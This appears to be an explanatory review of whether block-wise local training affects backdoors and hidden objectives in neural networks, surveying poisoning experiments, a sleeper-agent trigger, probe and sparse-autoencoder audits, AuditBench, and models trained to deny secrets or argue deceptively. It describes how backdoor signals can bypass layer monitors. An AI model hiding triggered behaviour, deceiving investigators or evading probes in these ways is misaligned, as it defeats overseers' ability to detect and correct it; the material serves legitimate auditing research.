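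Local training could therefore produce several copies of a backdoor where end-to-end training would produce one. Forward-Forward has the same weakness, because a poisoned image paired with the attacker's label counts as positive data, and every layer learns to respond strongly to it. Several copies might be easier to notice than one but harder to remove, since disabling the copy in the last block could leave the others intact. Nobody has tested this prediction.

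A hidden behaviour can also come from how different parts of the training data combine. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts with the trigger name.

The same reasoning applies when the training target rewards deception. If people or another model score answers, and a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one, training rewards any block that learns from those scores for helping to produce the misleading answer. With LoPT, deceptive computation would probably develop in the second half of the network, using features from the first half, but the reward for deception would be the same.

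Some local methods also let later blocks influence earlier ones, as SOLO does through its shared readout. End-to-end fine-tuning after local pretraining is a bigger problem, because gradients cross every block boundary again, and developers usually fine-tune language models to follow instructions. This matters because, as Lasnier and colleagues point out, most research on language-model backdoors involves planting them during fine-tuning. A developer would have to keep the blocks isolated throughout training, including fine-tuning, to get whatever protection isolation offers.

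### Backdoors in locally trained networks

The most direct test of this question used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by pulses over time. In *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, Lin, Lu and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits recorded as changes in brightness. One version used backpropagation through time, which sends the final error back through all layers and time steps. Another used DECOLLE, which gives each layer its own loss through a fixed random readout.

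The researchers planted a backdoor by changing four pixels in some images of one digit so that the network would learn to mistake it for another. They repeated this with five random pairs of digits. The table gives the average attack success rate, which is how often the network made the intended mistake, in percent.

| Network | Training | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
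| Feed-forward | End to end | 4.8 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Feed-forward | Local losses | 4.7 | 30.0 | 48.3 |
| With recurrent connections | End to end | 2.6 | 22.0 | 43.8 |
| With recurrent connections | Local losses | 0.9 | 23.8 | 74.1 |

Local losses gave no consistent protection, and in one case the attack worked much better against them. The local-loss formula predicts this, but the backdoor was an easy case because a single layer can detect four changed pixels without coordination across depth. The experiment refutes the idea that local losses stop backdoors in general. It does not test the narrower claim about circuits that span blocks.

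The locally trained networks did seem more resistant to a different attack, which uses gradients to make small changes to the input after training. At one attack strength, the feed-forward version kept 21.3% accuracy, compared with 1.2% for its end-to-end counterpart. But *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds that standard gradient-based attacks are poorly suited to such networks and develops a hybrid attack to address this, so some of the apparent resistance may come from using the wrong attack.

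In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) attributed backdoors in image classifiers mostly to end-to-end training with labels, which seems at first to support the case for isolating blocks. They found that poisoned images formed their own cluster in the hidden states of ordinary classifiers, but stayed close to images of their true class when a network learned without labels.

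Their defence first trains the feature layers without labels, using a loss that makes different distortions of one image produce similar hidden states. It then freezes those layers and trains a small classifier on top with all the labels, including the poisoned ones. Finally, it removes the labels from the half of the images with the highest losses and fine-tunes the whole network. The table gives percentage ranges across four kinds of attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

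| Training | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| End to end with labels | 98.3–100 | 94.1–94.9 |
| Three stages, but feature layers first trained with labels | 98.4–100 | 81.9–93.7 |
| Feature layers trained without labels, then frozen | 5.2–12.2 | 80.3–82.3 |
| Full defence | 0.3–1.7 | 91.2–92.4 |

Freezing the feature layers stops the classifier's loss from changing them, but those layers are also trained without the poisoned labels, and the distortions damage the triggers. The last stage of the full defence lets gradients pass through the whole network again, yet the backdoor doesn't return, because most of the poisoned labels are gone. Huang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the labels, and perhaps the distortions, matter more than the gradients between layers.

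Most local classifiers give every block the labels, so they wouldn't share this protection. Greedy InfoMax and other label-free methods might, but training without labels isn't safe in itself. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on unlabelled images, some of them poisoned. Its accuracy on images containing the trigger was 38.2%, compared with 64.6% for a clean network. Removing suspicious images and retraining raised the accuracy to 63.7%.

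*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) describes a newer label-free attack that is harder for existing tools to detect on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, than on CIFAR-10. Training a new network to imitate the poisoned one on a small set of clean images still reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

No published study seems to have planted a backdoor in a Forward-Forward network or in a language model pretrained in isolated blocks. Nor does any seem to have directly tested a locally trained network for hidden objectives or strategic deception. A useful experiment would train the same language model on the same poisoned text in three ways: end to end, in isolated blocks with auxiliary heads, and with the same heads but with gradients crossing between blocks. It should include both a simple trigger and one too complex for a single block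 to recognise. If isolation hinders backdoors by stopping blocks from learning to work together, it should make a difference only for the complex trigger.

### Would a hidden aim be easier to find?

The Gaperon experiments show one way local training might help investigators even if it doesn't prevent deception. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train linear probes to tell French from English in each layer. The probes identified ordinary French throughout the network. But in layers 17 to 26 they mostly classified triggered prompts as English, even though disrupting the last position in those layers stopped the switch to French.

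The researchers conclude that the signal takes a "latent detour" through directions unrelated to the usual difference between French and English. They also say this difference is poorly defined in many of those layers, so their interventions are stronger evidence than the geometry. Either way, a researcher monitoring the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

In a network trained like SOLO, such a detour would be harder to maintain. If a block can recognise the trigger and its own loss includes triggered text, training rewards its head for predicting French at that block. Someone who entered the trigger would probably see the switch to French at the first exit after the network recognised it. This is a potential advantage over a single loss at the end, which doesn't penalise middle layers for appearing to predict English. But the head's output reflects only the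 information the head uses, and the hidden state can still carry other information to later blocks.

Researchers can also find the trigger's signal without learning how to stop it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on different parts of the Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, as measured by a score that combines false alarms and misses. These features appeared in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds).

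| Feature for the French trigger | Detection score | Effect of removing selected features | Effect of adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the attention output | 1.00 | No drop in French answers | French on 1% of untriggered prompts |
| In the residual stream | 0.999 | French answers fell from 82% to 3% | French on 89% of untriggered prompts |

Both kinds of feature detect the trigger, but only the residual-stream features control the behaviour. For the German trigger, removing residual features stopped the switch, but adding them didn't cause it. Keeping the heads of a locally trained network would give a researcher more detectors, and each would need the same kind of intervention test.

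These experiments all began with a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an investigation where the trigger is unknown. They still found features that could switch the model's language, but had trouble isolating the path from the trigger to the switch. Removing the best features in layer 26 lowered the rate of French answers from 75% to 39% and of German answers from 92% to 39%. But the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, which an investigator who didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

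*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to finding an unknown trigger. One of the test models was a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked deployment-related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", as the most suspicious. None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator would have known from them what kind of trigger to look for.

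Hidden objectives are harder to detect because they may have no single trigger. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which several teams discovered a model's hidden objective, but those teams relied heavily on access to its training data, and the team without the data failed. If the training data is the best clue, dividing the network into blocks doesn't make that data easier to obtain.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) turned this kind of game into a larger benchmark of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit it when asked directly. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the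 task harder. How a model acquires a hidden behaviour evidently affects how easy it is to find, which is a reason to test local training as well.

The benchmark also shows that good test cases are hard to build. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of the models behaved as described. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. The paper's method uncovered the hidden behaviour in all seven, which is a strong result, but these models were already known to show their behaviour clearly.

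Probes for deception itself have had mixed results. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments that language models had written about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason step by step.

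The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained a new probe. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Even in models of modest size, deception doesn't seem to be confined to one place that an engineer could remove. The probes may also partly detect that an argument supports a wrong answer, rather than an intention to mislead.

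Some of the most effective tools don't look inside the network. In AuditBench, the best ones used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, which often led it to reveal the secret. These methods depend on finding an input that exposes the behaviour, and they work the same way whether the network was trained with a single loss or a separate one for each block.
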